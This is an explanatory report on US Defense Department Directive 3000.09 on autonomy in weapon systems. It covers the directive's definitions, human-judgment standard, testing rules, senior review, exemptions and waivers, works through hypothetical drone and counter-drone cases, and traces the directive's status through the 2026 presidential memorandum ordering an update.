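# DoD Directive 3000.09 on Autonomy in Weapon Systems: Status and Application since 2025

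## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, issued it on 21 November 2012. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. DoD must cancel, extend or revise each of its directives within ten years, and a rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, with 24 pages instead of 15. Horowitz, who then directed the DoD office responsible for the rewrite, told reporters that day that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

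Directive 3000.09 is an internal Defense Department order, not a law passed by Congress, and it binds only the department's own offices, the armed services and the military commands. The department can rewrite it, and a president can tell the department to do so. President Trump did so in a June 2026 memorandum, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the text, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The January 2023 version is the baseline for judging any later change.

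### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive sorts weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition because, after a crew launches it, it finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters by itself.

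An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, so it still counts as autonomous, but a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. A sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic, and the gun selects and fires at incoming objects.

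A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a pilot chooses an aircraft and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided that a person still decides what to attack.

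The directive uses the phrase "specific target group" to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, but the 2012 version did not define it. The 2023 glossary limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a type of target, such as a particular model of tank. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model that it can find is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text.

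The definition does not settle every case. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may still hunt them one by one as targets that an operator "selected".

The directive classifies a weapon by its intended use as well as its technical ability. Altius drones, made by the defense company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate with each other, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. A weapon operated this way can count as semi-autonomous. If it also has a mode in which its makers or users intend it to select targets itself, it counts as autonomous for review, even if that mode is rarely used.

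### Human judgment

Every weapon in these categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense divides the resulting duties among several groups.

Designers must build controls that a trained operator can readily understand. The controls must make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that the relevant staff must be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre links this addition to the rise of deep learning, the branch of AI built on large neural networks, whose workings are often hard to explain.

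Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The senior commanders who run US operations may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise the required judgment, and must keep reviewing that training and the accompanying doctrine.

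The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained why in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper argues that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. For example, a computer can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner can, so less human involvement may be appropriate for that task. The paper concerns the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 rewrite kept the key phrase.

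The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgment over the use of force, if they reflexively approve every strike the machine recommends. Automation can also support judgment by taking over routine tasks, which leaves a person more time to understand the wider situation. On this account, a human approval step is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the standard.

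That is why the standard differs from a rule that a human must be "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. The directive does not use the phrase, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose. The human decision can come earlier, as in his example of a future air-to-air missile used where radio links do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its sensor, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Nobody can recall the missile after launch. On Horowitz's reading, the commander and the operator have both supplied human judgment before the missile finds a target, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

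The standard is harder to apply in other cases. Horowitz imagines a later generation of the Air Force's uncrewed combat jets with permission to attack enemy bombers across a war zone, and argues that the commander who authorized the mission would remain accountable for what the jets did. An autonomous tank is a harder case because it would encounter a much greater variety of targets and surroundings, and he expects it to need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see such a weapon working without loss of accountability. This is a sensible interpretation from someone who knows the text well, but another official could draw the line elsewhere without contradicting the directive.

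People inside the military have misread the policy too. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong".

### Testing

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, regardless of which purchasing route a program follows or how closely the Pentagon's central offices oversee it. Even a guided missile that needs no special approval from senior officials must meet them. Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job. The weapon must then go through developmental testing, which engineers use to find faults, and operational testing, which resembles actual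 use by military units.

These tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings against an adaptive adversary, meaning an enemy who changes tactics and takes practicable countermeasures. The directive's list of possible causes of failure suggests what this involves: jamming, decoys, false signals, cyberattacks, coding errors, lost communications, human error and situations nobody foresaw. Testers must also look for emergent behavior, which appears only when the parts of a complex system interact. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

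The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2018 US paper illustrates the need for a time limit with a ceasefire that might come into force between the authorization of an attack and the attack itself, which would make a strike on a once-valid target unintended. The 2012 version of the directive limited only time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the text sets no maximum number of hours or square miles, so the limits depend on the commander's intentions.

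The 2023 rewrite loosened the language in one respect. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons met these conditions, while the 2023 policy section requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do. Scharre describes this as a softer requirement. However, "ensure" still appears at the start of the 2023 section on testing, so the change is less clear-cut than a comparison of the two policy sections suggests. In the new glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk.

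Testing continues after the weapon's initial operational tests. Later changes must undergo suitable checks to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. If a change creates a new "operating state", a technical term for the system's status, testers must study how the weapon behaves in that state, and a large enough change may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of such a change. The directive does not mention machine learning by name, but the example fits because software that learns from new data may start to behave in ways that earlier tests did not cover.

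Much of the testing regime depends on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of weapons testing under realistic conditions. The 2012 version required tests of each new operating state unconditionally. The 2023 version requires them "as directed by the DOT&E" and uses the same phrase for collecting data after initial testing. The service that owns the weapon must also coordinate with DOT&E and the department's research chief to monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests.

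### Senior review and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, in addition to the ordinary checks, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts certain categories from this senior review, including purely semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defenses against incoming attacks. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the rewrite was meant to clarify that these are exemptions from the review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do". The Congressional Research Service describes the review as also covering semi-autonomous systems, but the directive's text exempts those with no autonomous mode.

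| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who must approve | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The system, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
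| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that rapid reprogramming works |
| Failures | The design minimizes them, and the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, along with a scheme for monitoring changes |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

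If a weapon contains AI, the officials must also check it against the department's 2020 AI ethical principles. One of these requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

For the largest purchasing programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when a program enters full engineering development. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and even a prototype needs the second approval if troops will use it in operations. A new version needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ so substantially that the original approval doesn't cover it.

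The 2023 version created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support this process. Its members come from the offices of the approving under secretaries, the department's lawyers, its chief AI office, DOT&E and the Joint Staff. The group helps prepare a case for the officials who decide and, if a service asks, advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but it does not approve anything itself. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group exists to "put the paper package together". The service or agency developing a weapon must submit it, so in practice it also makes the first judgment about whether the review applies. A separate provision calls for those who claim an exemption to document their reasoning. Scharre compares this provision, which the old directive lacked, to a box to tick in the purchasing process.

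A weapon that needs the review can go without it only if the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, waives it for "urgent military need". Any one of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, can request the waiver. The 2023 version changed the "and" joining these officials in the 2012 version to "or", and Scharre infers that they no longer all need to agree. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

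The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the general testing rules or the duty to design for human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept legal review compulsory, and the 2023 clause drops that exception. However, a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they acquire or modify, so the obligation appears to survive a waiver.

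### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone, however autonomous the drone is. It also does not apply to organizations outside the Department of Defense, including the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

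Early science and technology work is not on that list, but it needs no special approval. The first senior review comes only at formal development, after research, prototyping and initial experiments, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Horowitz goes further, writing that nothing in the directive regulates these activities. This is correct about permission to begin, but somewhat too strong for the directive as a whole, which applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of weapons and requires the services to design for human judgment.

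### Human Rights Watch's objections

In a February 2023 critique written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called the directive a serious policy but an inadequate response to the risks. It welcomed the new limit on geographic area. It counted the waiver among the significant loopholes kept from the 2012 version, because a waiver lets a weapon be developed and fielded without the senior review. The group asked for limited use of waivers and for transparency about the reviews.

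Its other main criticism is that the language is vague. Neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The group also objected that the rewrite deleted several references to "control", which it prefers because the word covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to stop a weapon. At a briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the deletion was for "technical accuracy" and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The government's case for flexibility explains why "appropriate" has no single meaning, but outsiders still have no test for telling when a weapon falls short.

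The group's objection to the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group feared that the definition would leave out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts civilians. The official said the change was meant to broaden the term, and the definition still expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Human Rights Watch wants the United States to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. When the department released the directive, Horowitz explained that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but "lays out requirements." This description is accurate, but it confirms the lack of a ban that the group objects to. A better defense is that the requirements can stop a weapon in practice. Horowitz notes that a weapon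 that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review. He also finds it much easier to imagine software being proven effective against ships and aircraft than against individual people, because it would have to judge who is a combatant. After a waiver, the services would still have to conduct a legal review, but the under secretaries and the vice chairman would no longer have to verify that they had done so.

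## Which drones and counter-drone weapons need senior review?

Many drones and counter-drone weapons do not need senior review, so they do not need a waiver. Whether a weapon needs review usually depends on who selects the target, whether an operator can stop the attack, what the weapon is defending and what kind of force it uses. Autonomy in other functions does not count. CSIS gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted hypersonic missiles to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics", which would not trigger review because the AI would be steering the missile rather than selecting its target. This section describes the rules in the January 2023 text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave that as the directive's last update in July 2026, a month after the president ordered a new one.

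### The four exemptions

The directive lists four kinds of weapon that can skip the senior review. They still go through ordinary purchasing approval, testing and legal review.

| Exempt weapon | Targets | Conditions on use | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No restriction | Any purpose and any kind of force, provided the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous operation | Selects the individual targets or specific target groups |
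| Supervised defense of installations and crewed platforms | Materiel only | Local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel or a platform with personnel aboard | Can stop an engagement, on site or over a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Materiel only | Defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment | Can stop an engagement |
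| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | Materiel only | Any purpose consistent with the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons | None required |

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, as opposed to people. In the 2012 version, the exemption for supervised defenses ruled out "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre thinks the substance is unchanged. But equipment often has people in it. Breaking Defense gave the example of an enemy tank with its crew inside, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet there was "a lot of vagueness there". The limit to materiel applies only to the exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the exemption for local defense may be legitimate, but objects that autonomous weapons may still target people once senior officials have approved them.

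Non-kinetic force works without physical impact. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, which would include jamming. A jammer that cuts an enemy drone's radio link could therefore choose its targets without human supervision and still need no senior review. The exemption covers only weapons that apply no other kind of force, so a system that pairs a jammer with a gun does not qualify.

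The 2023 revision broadened the defensive exemptions. The old exemption covered staffed bases and weapons aboard crewed platforms, and Scharre reads it as requiring the weapon and its supervisors to be in the same place, where someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text lets the supervisor work over a network. It also adds an exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which previously needed senior approval to carry such a weapon. Scharre notes that this exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks.

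Kallenborn thinks that the word "defending" could be read very broadly. For example, a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself could wander near an enemy tank formation and open fire on the tanks, although no senior official had approved the weapon. The directive partly supports this reading. It has no test for separating a vehicle's defense from its mission, and a vehicle in enemy territory is under threat nearly all the time. But an operator must be able to stop the cannon, and a robot that a unit sends out to hunt tanks is attacking, not defending.

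### Four hypothetical weapons

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It starts with weapons that already have approval or serve only as semi-autonomous weapons, then goes through the other exemptions in turn. A weapon that fits no exemption needs the review.

A small attack drone that steers itself into a truck needs no senior review if its operator saw the truck on a video screen and marked it, because a person selected the individual target, as with a fire-and-forget missile. The radio link may drop on the way, as long as the drone continues toward the marked truck. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 worked roughly like this, according to Just Security, with operators picking the targets on their screens and drones able to correct their flight paths after losing the signal.

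The answer would change if the drone were designed to look for another truck whenever it lost the first. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version dropped this explicit ban, but its definitions lead to much the same result, because a drone built to choose a new target after losing its link has an autonomous mode.

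A simpler drone may fall outside the directive. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and this exclusion seems to cover a one-way attack drone that a pilot flies by video until impact. If the drone homed in on its target automatically for the last few hundred meters, the directive's testing rules would apply, but the drone still would not need senior review.

If the operator gives the homing drone a search area and tells it to strike any truck of a certain model, the drone needs senior review at both stages. The operator has chosen a type of truck rather than a "specific target group", and none of the exemptions covers such an attack.

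Drawing a tight boundary around the search area does not exempt the drone from senior review, since every weapon under the directive must already keep its engagements within suitable limits of time and area. An operator who watches the video and can call off the attack makes the drone operator-supervised, but supervised weapons that use kinetic force are exempt only when they are defending something. If the drone instead pauses to send back an image of each truck and attacks only the one that the operator picks, it is semi-autonomous again and therefore exempt.

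A gun that shoots down drones over a base does not need senior review, even though it is autonomous under the definition. In its automatic mode it picks out incoming drones and fires while an operator watches. It is exempt because the operator can stop it, it fires at equipment, and it protects an installation with people on it from attack. Militaries have long used weapons of this general kind. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Colonel Pelini thought in 2021 that existing policy forbade weapons like this gun, but CSIS points out that the directive expressly exempted them from the review.

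Whether the gun is exempt depends chiefly on whether its operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage; being able to watch it is not enough. The other conditions can fail too. The directive does not define a "time-critical" or "saturation" attack, and a lone drone taking pictures over the fence is arguably not attacking. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that unauthorized flights over US bases have raised fears of surveillance, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told officials to record any delay in approving counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction". It is also unclear whether the exemptions cover soldiers on foot. They mention installations, crewed platforms and uncrewed vehicles, and a patrol that has stopped in a field may be none of these.

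The last weapon is an interceptor drone that patrols over the same base, chooses an incoming drone by itself and rams it. Nobody can stop it after launch. It needs the senior review at both stages, even though it protects the same people from the same threat as the gun. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that an operator supervises. The exemption for jammers doesn't cover it either, because ramming is kinetic force.

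The lack of a recall button does not trigger the review by itself. If an operator had selected the particular incoming drone before launch, the interceptor would be an ordinary fire-and-forget weapon and therefore semi-autonomous. A gun can count as supervised even though its bullets cannot be recalled, because its operator can prevent the next burst. A launcher that fires homing interceptors at targets it has chosen might qualify in the same way, if its operator can interrupt the engagement in time. The patrolling interceptor does not qualify, because it chooses its target after the operator has lost any power to intervene.

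A supervised gun could end up in the same position if the network linking it to a distant operator failed. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must let operators end engagements "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A gun that nobody could stop once the network went down would therefore seem to fall outside the definition and lose the exemption. Designers could avoid the problem by making the gun cease fire when it loses its link, or the base could keep someone beside it, but the directive does not expressly require either. Breaking Defense reached a different conclusion, that under the 2023 text the gun may go on firing. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before an attack, or kill people if the gun fires in error, as Patriot missile launchers did in 2003.

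### Capability or intended use?

These answers depend on everyone agreeing on what a weapon is for. Noah Tan noted in Just Security in July 2026 that militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", even though the weapons could choose their own targets.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous weapons by intent, so the same drone can meet both definitions. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. An essay from the Hoover Institution (2025) uses capability as the test, counting older air defenses as autonomous because they can engage targets unaided "if allowed to do so". The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intent instead. It covers weapons without any modes "in which they are intended to function as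 an autonomous weapon system".

Suppose a drone has a working search-and-strike mode, but its manual tells crews never to use it. Scharre reads the directive as requiring review for a weapon with an autonomous mode. The wording of the exemption mostly supports this, since it concerns how the weapon is supposed to behave in that mode, however unlikely a crew is to select it. But the question in the flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous weapon. An office that wanted to skip the review could cite the manual and answer yes.

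Scharre's reading is better for any mode that a crew can switch on in the field. The senior officials are supposed to verify that tests cover the weapon's behavior and that operators have trained with it, and forbidding the mode in a manual does not ensure either. The case is less clear when a software lock that only the manufacturer can open blocks the mode. The crew cannot use the mode, so it is hard to call it a mode of operation of the fielded weapon, although one update could make it so. If the drone has cameras and processors good enough for autonomous attack but nobody has written the software, there is no autonomous mode to review yet.

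The directive accepts that procedures can make a weapon semi-autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch may home in on whatever its seeker finds when it switches on, but it still counts as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in view. Those tactics carry out a choice the operator has already made, whereas a rule against switching on an autonomous mode involves no such choice and gives no protection if someone breaks it.

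Outsiders cannot easily find out which reading the armed services follow. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told civil society groups in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fall under the directive, but the official would not discuss specific weapons. Outsiders could learn which reading the services follow from the paperwork for each exemption, but the directive does not require the department to publish it.

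### When an update or a new use changes the answer

A drone that was semi-autonomous when the Army bought it can become autonomous through a software update. Under the 2023 version, a modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous brings it into the senior review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, notes that this applies even to a weapon that has been in use for years. The exemptions still apply, so an update that gave a manually operated base-defense gun a supervised automatic mode might need no review. A small update may also have little or no formal development stage, in which case only the approval before fielding would have much effect.

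Weapons that have already passed the review need a new one only if they change substantially. This partly addresses a concern that Gregory Allen of CSIS raised in 2022, before DoD rewrote the directive. Developers retrain machine-learning software as battlefield conditions change, and Allen warned that requiring a senior review for every retraining could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He proposed that officials approve the retraining process, the procedures for testing updates, and a list of new features that would require another review.

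The 2023 text does not go that far. Retraining the truck-hunting drone to recognize the same model of truck in snow would probably stay within its approval, unless the officials had approved it only for a particular climate. Training it to attack another kind of vehicle would change its intended targets and might well require a new review. Whether a change needs review depends largely on how broadly the officials word the original approval.

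A change in how a weapon is used can also make senior review necessary, even if its software stays the same. The senior commanders who run US operations must ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. If the base gun's operator walked away and left it firing automatically, the gun would no longer qualify for its exemption. If a commander told crews to switch on the drone's forbidden search mode, that use would need senior approval, or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary in an urgent case. Commanders already had this duty in 2012. They can fulfill it only if they know which exemption each of their weapons relies on, and the directive sets up no separate way to catch a mistake.

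A case from Libya shows how hard it is to establish such a change of use. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. Tan recounts that a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

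### Do the definitions need an overhaul?

Tan argues that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. Tan mainly proposes that the Pentagon explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and how its categories apply to "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for military AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation.

The existing text is clearer than the first proposal implies. Tan infers from the directive's examples that a broad class such as "any armored vehicle" may be too vague to count as a specific target group, but the glossary explicitly excludes general classes and types of target. The directive is therefore clear about both the drone that homes on one truck and the drone that seeks any truck of a particular model.

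Tan's example of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive falls between these two cases, and the text needs revision to cover it. One sensible rule would be that the operator's choice still holds if the drones have tracked each tank since the operator selected the formation. Drones that have lost the tanks and must search for anything of that model would be attacking a type of target. The Pentagon could add this rule to the glossary in a sentence or two, which supports Tan's view that an overhaul is unnecessary.

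Tan's proposals do less for counter-drone weapons because the existing definitions already distinguish a supervised gun from an interceptor that nobody can stop. The exemptions are worded more loosely. The Pentagon could explain what counts as "defending" a vehicle, what makes an attack "time-critical" and what a supervised weapon must do when it loses its communications link.

Tan also treats a weapon as autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select targets, although the directive's definition requires only that it "can". Adding authorization to the definition would make it easier to field a capable drone as semi-autonomous merely by ordering crews not to use its autonomous mode. Tan further reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but there is little support for this in the text. The directive requires approval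 for a weapon like the truck-hunting drone, but readers cannot tell from that requirement whether anyone has approved one.

The proposal on agentic warfare identifies a real gap, though a narrower one than Tan suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that command software which merges sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike can itself "select and engage" in the directive's sense. If such software, instead of a person, picks the truck for the homing drone, the drone no longer fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it flies exactly as before. That definition requires an operator to select the target, and the glossary defines an operator as "a person."

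It is less clear what the armed services would have to submit for review. The directive covers only weapon systems. If one office buys a drone and another buys the software that commands it, the first could reason that the drone does not select targets and the second that the software is unarmed, so neither might submit its purchase for review. The update could prevent this by requiring officials to review the drone and its software as a single weapon system.

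## Has the directive stayed in force since January 2025?

The January 2023 text stayed in force through 2025 and at least until August 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official register of directives, still listed it in a copy from 13 August 2026. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has replaced it since, but the evidence after August is thin. A directive binds the department until the department cancels or replaces it, even if a new president takes office. The ten-year limit on directives will not force a revision of this one until January 2033.

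By then President Trump had ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no new text, press release or notice to Congress.

| Date | Event | Status of the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | The rewritten directive takes effect | In force |
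| 20 January 2025 | Trump's second term begins | Unchanged |
| 5 September 2025 | An executive order gives the department a second name, Department of War | Unchanged, under its old title and number |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Hegseth orders faster adoption of AI | Unchanged |
| 26 March 2026 | The Congressional Research Service updates its primer on the policy | Current policy, according to the primer |
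| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11 | In force, with an update due in 90 days |
| 24 July 2026 | Just Security publishes its proposals for the update | In force, with the update still pending |
| 13 August 2026 | Date of the copy of the official register | Still on the register |
| 3 September 2026 | The deadline for the update passes | Unconfirmed |
| Early December 2026 | Searches find no update | Probably still in force |

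### The evidence up to August 2026

The register has columns for the latest change to each directive and for related memoranda, and the department used both during Trump's second term. For example, it recorded changes to the charters of two assistant secretaries in March and June 2025. Both columns are blank for Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the department did not formally amend it in 2025, since an amendment should have received a change number. However, the newest change on the register dates from 10 June 2026, so the August copy may not have included everything the department had issued by August.

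Washington Headquarters Services, which runs the department's issuances website, also publishes a list of recent documents. Its entries from 16 January to 7 May 2026 include directive-type memorandums, which the department uses to make policy before it can revise a directive. None of those memorandums concerns autonomous weapons, so the department does not appear to have changed the rules that way either, at least in those months.

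The Congressional Research Service, which is outside the department, reached the same view. Its primer of 26 March 2026 gives January 2023 as the most recent update and describes the senior review, the waiver and the working group in the present tense. The primer came out more than two months after Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in a memorandum that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. The Arms Control Association thought Hegseth's order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Any such reassessment had not formally changed the directive by the primer's date.

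These sources establish which rules applied, but not how faithfully officials followed them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

### What did Trump order in June 2026?

Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 orders the Secretary of War to "issue an update" to the directive. The update must be consistent with the policy aims in section 2 of the memorandum. Section 3(a) also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". CSIS calls this a "fixed revision cycle", but a review could end without any revision. Section 3(a) does not mention the senior review, the waiver, the exemptions or the definitions, so the Pentagon could comply by amending a few sentences or by writing a new text.

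The memorandum did not suspend the 2023 version while the update is pending. Trump was explicit when he wanted to abolish a policy. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, along with "associated guidance". That phrase can hardly include Directive 3000.09, which is more than a year older than NSM-25. The same section also orders an update to the directive, which would make no sense if it repealed the directive. A missed deadline therefore leaves the 2023 text in force. Outsiders could not use the memorandum to sue over the delay, because its closing provisions rule out any legally enforceable right.

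NSM-25 covered much more than weapons. Its full title, given in the AI policy database AGORA under *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ranges from US leadership in AI to the technology's "safety, security, and trustworthiness." Nguyen and Horowitz separately assess its replacement, NSPM-11, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains that Biden's framework routed voluntary tests of the most advanced AI models through a civilian standards body, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies. The repeal of NSM-25 changed the policy surrounding the directive but did not change the directive's own rules for weapons.

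### The aims the update must match

Section 2 of the memorandum groups its aims under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the memorandum does not identify those barriers. The directive's review process is an obvious candidate because it requires three senior officials to approve a weapon twice. An official could argue that the process is necessary, but the memorandum's opening criticizes previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which suggests that this argument might be poorly received.

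Adaptation means using commercial and open-source AI. This could conflict with the 2023 text, which requires the relevant staff to be able to inspect and audit a weapon's technology and data sources. AI companies often keep their training data secret. If the Pentagon wants to put their models into weapons, it will have to obtain that information, change the requirement or apply it loosely.

Under assurance, the memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". How strict this requirement is depends on when the correction must come. Nguyen takes controllability to mean that people monitor the system while it runs and can stop it as soon as it goes wrong. That would be stricter than the directive, which lets senior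 officials approve a missile that finds its own target and can't be recalled. But if repairing the software before the next launch counts as corrective action, the requirement adds very little to the directive.

The memorandum also requires "rigorous" testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Most of these qualities come from computer security, and only reliability is close to the directive's main concern, which is whether a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The memorandum's separate definition of robustness partly addresses that concern, since it includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". The directive's existing testing rules would satisfy the memorandum, but much weaker rules might also satisfy it.

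The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, because the Pentagon had to update its rules on weapons a month before standard methods for testing national security AI were due. The memorandum gives officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit those methods.

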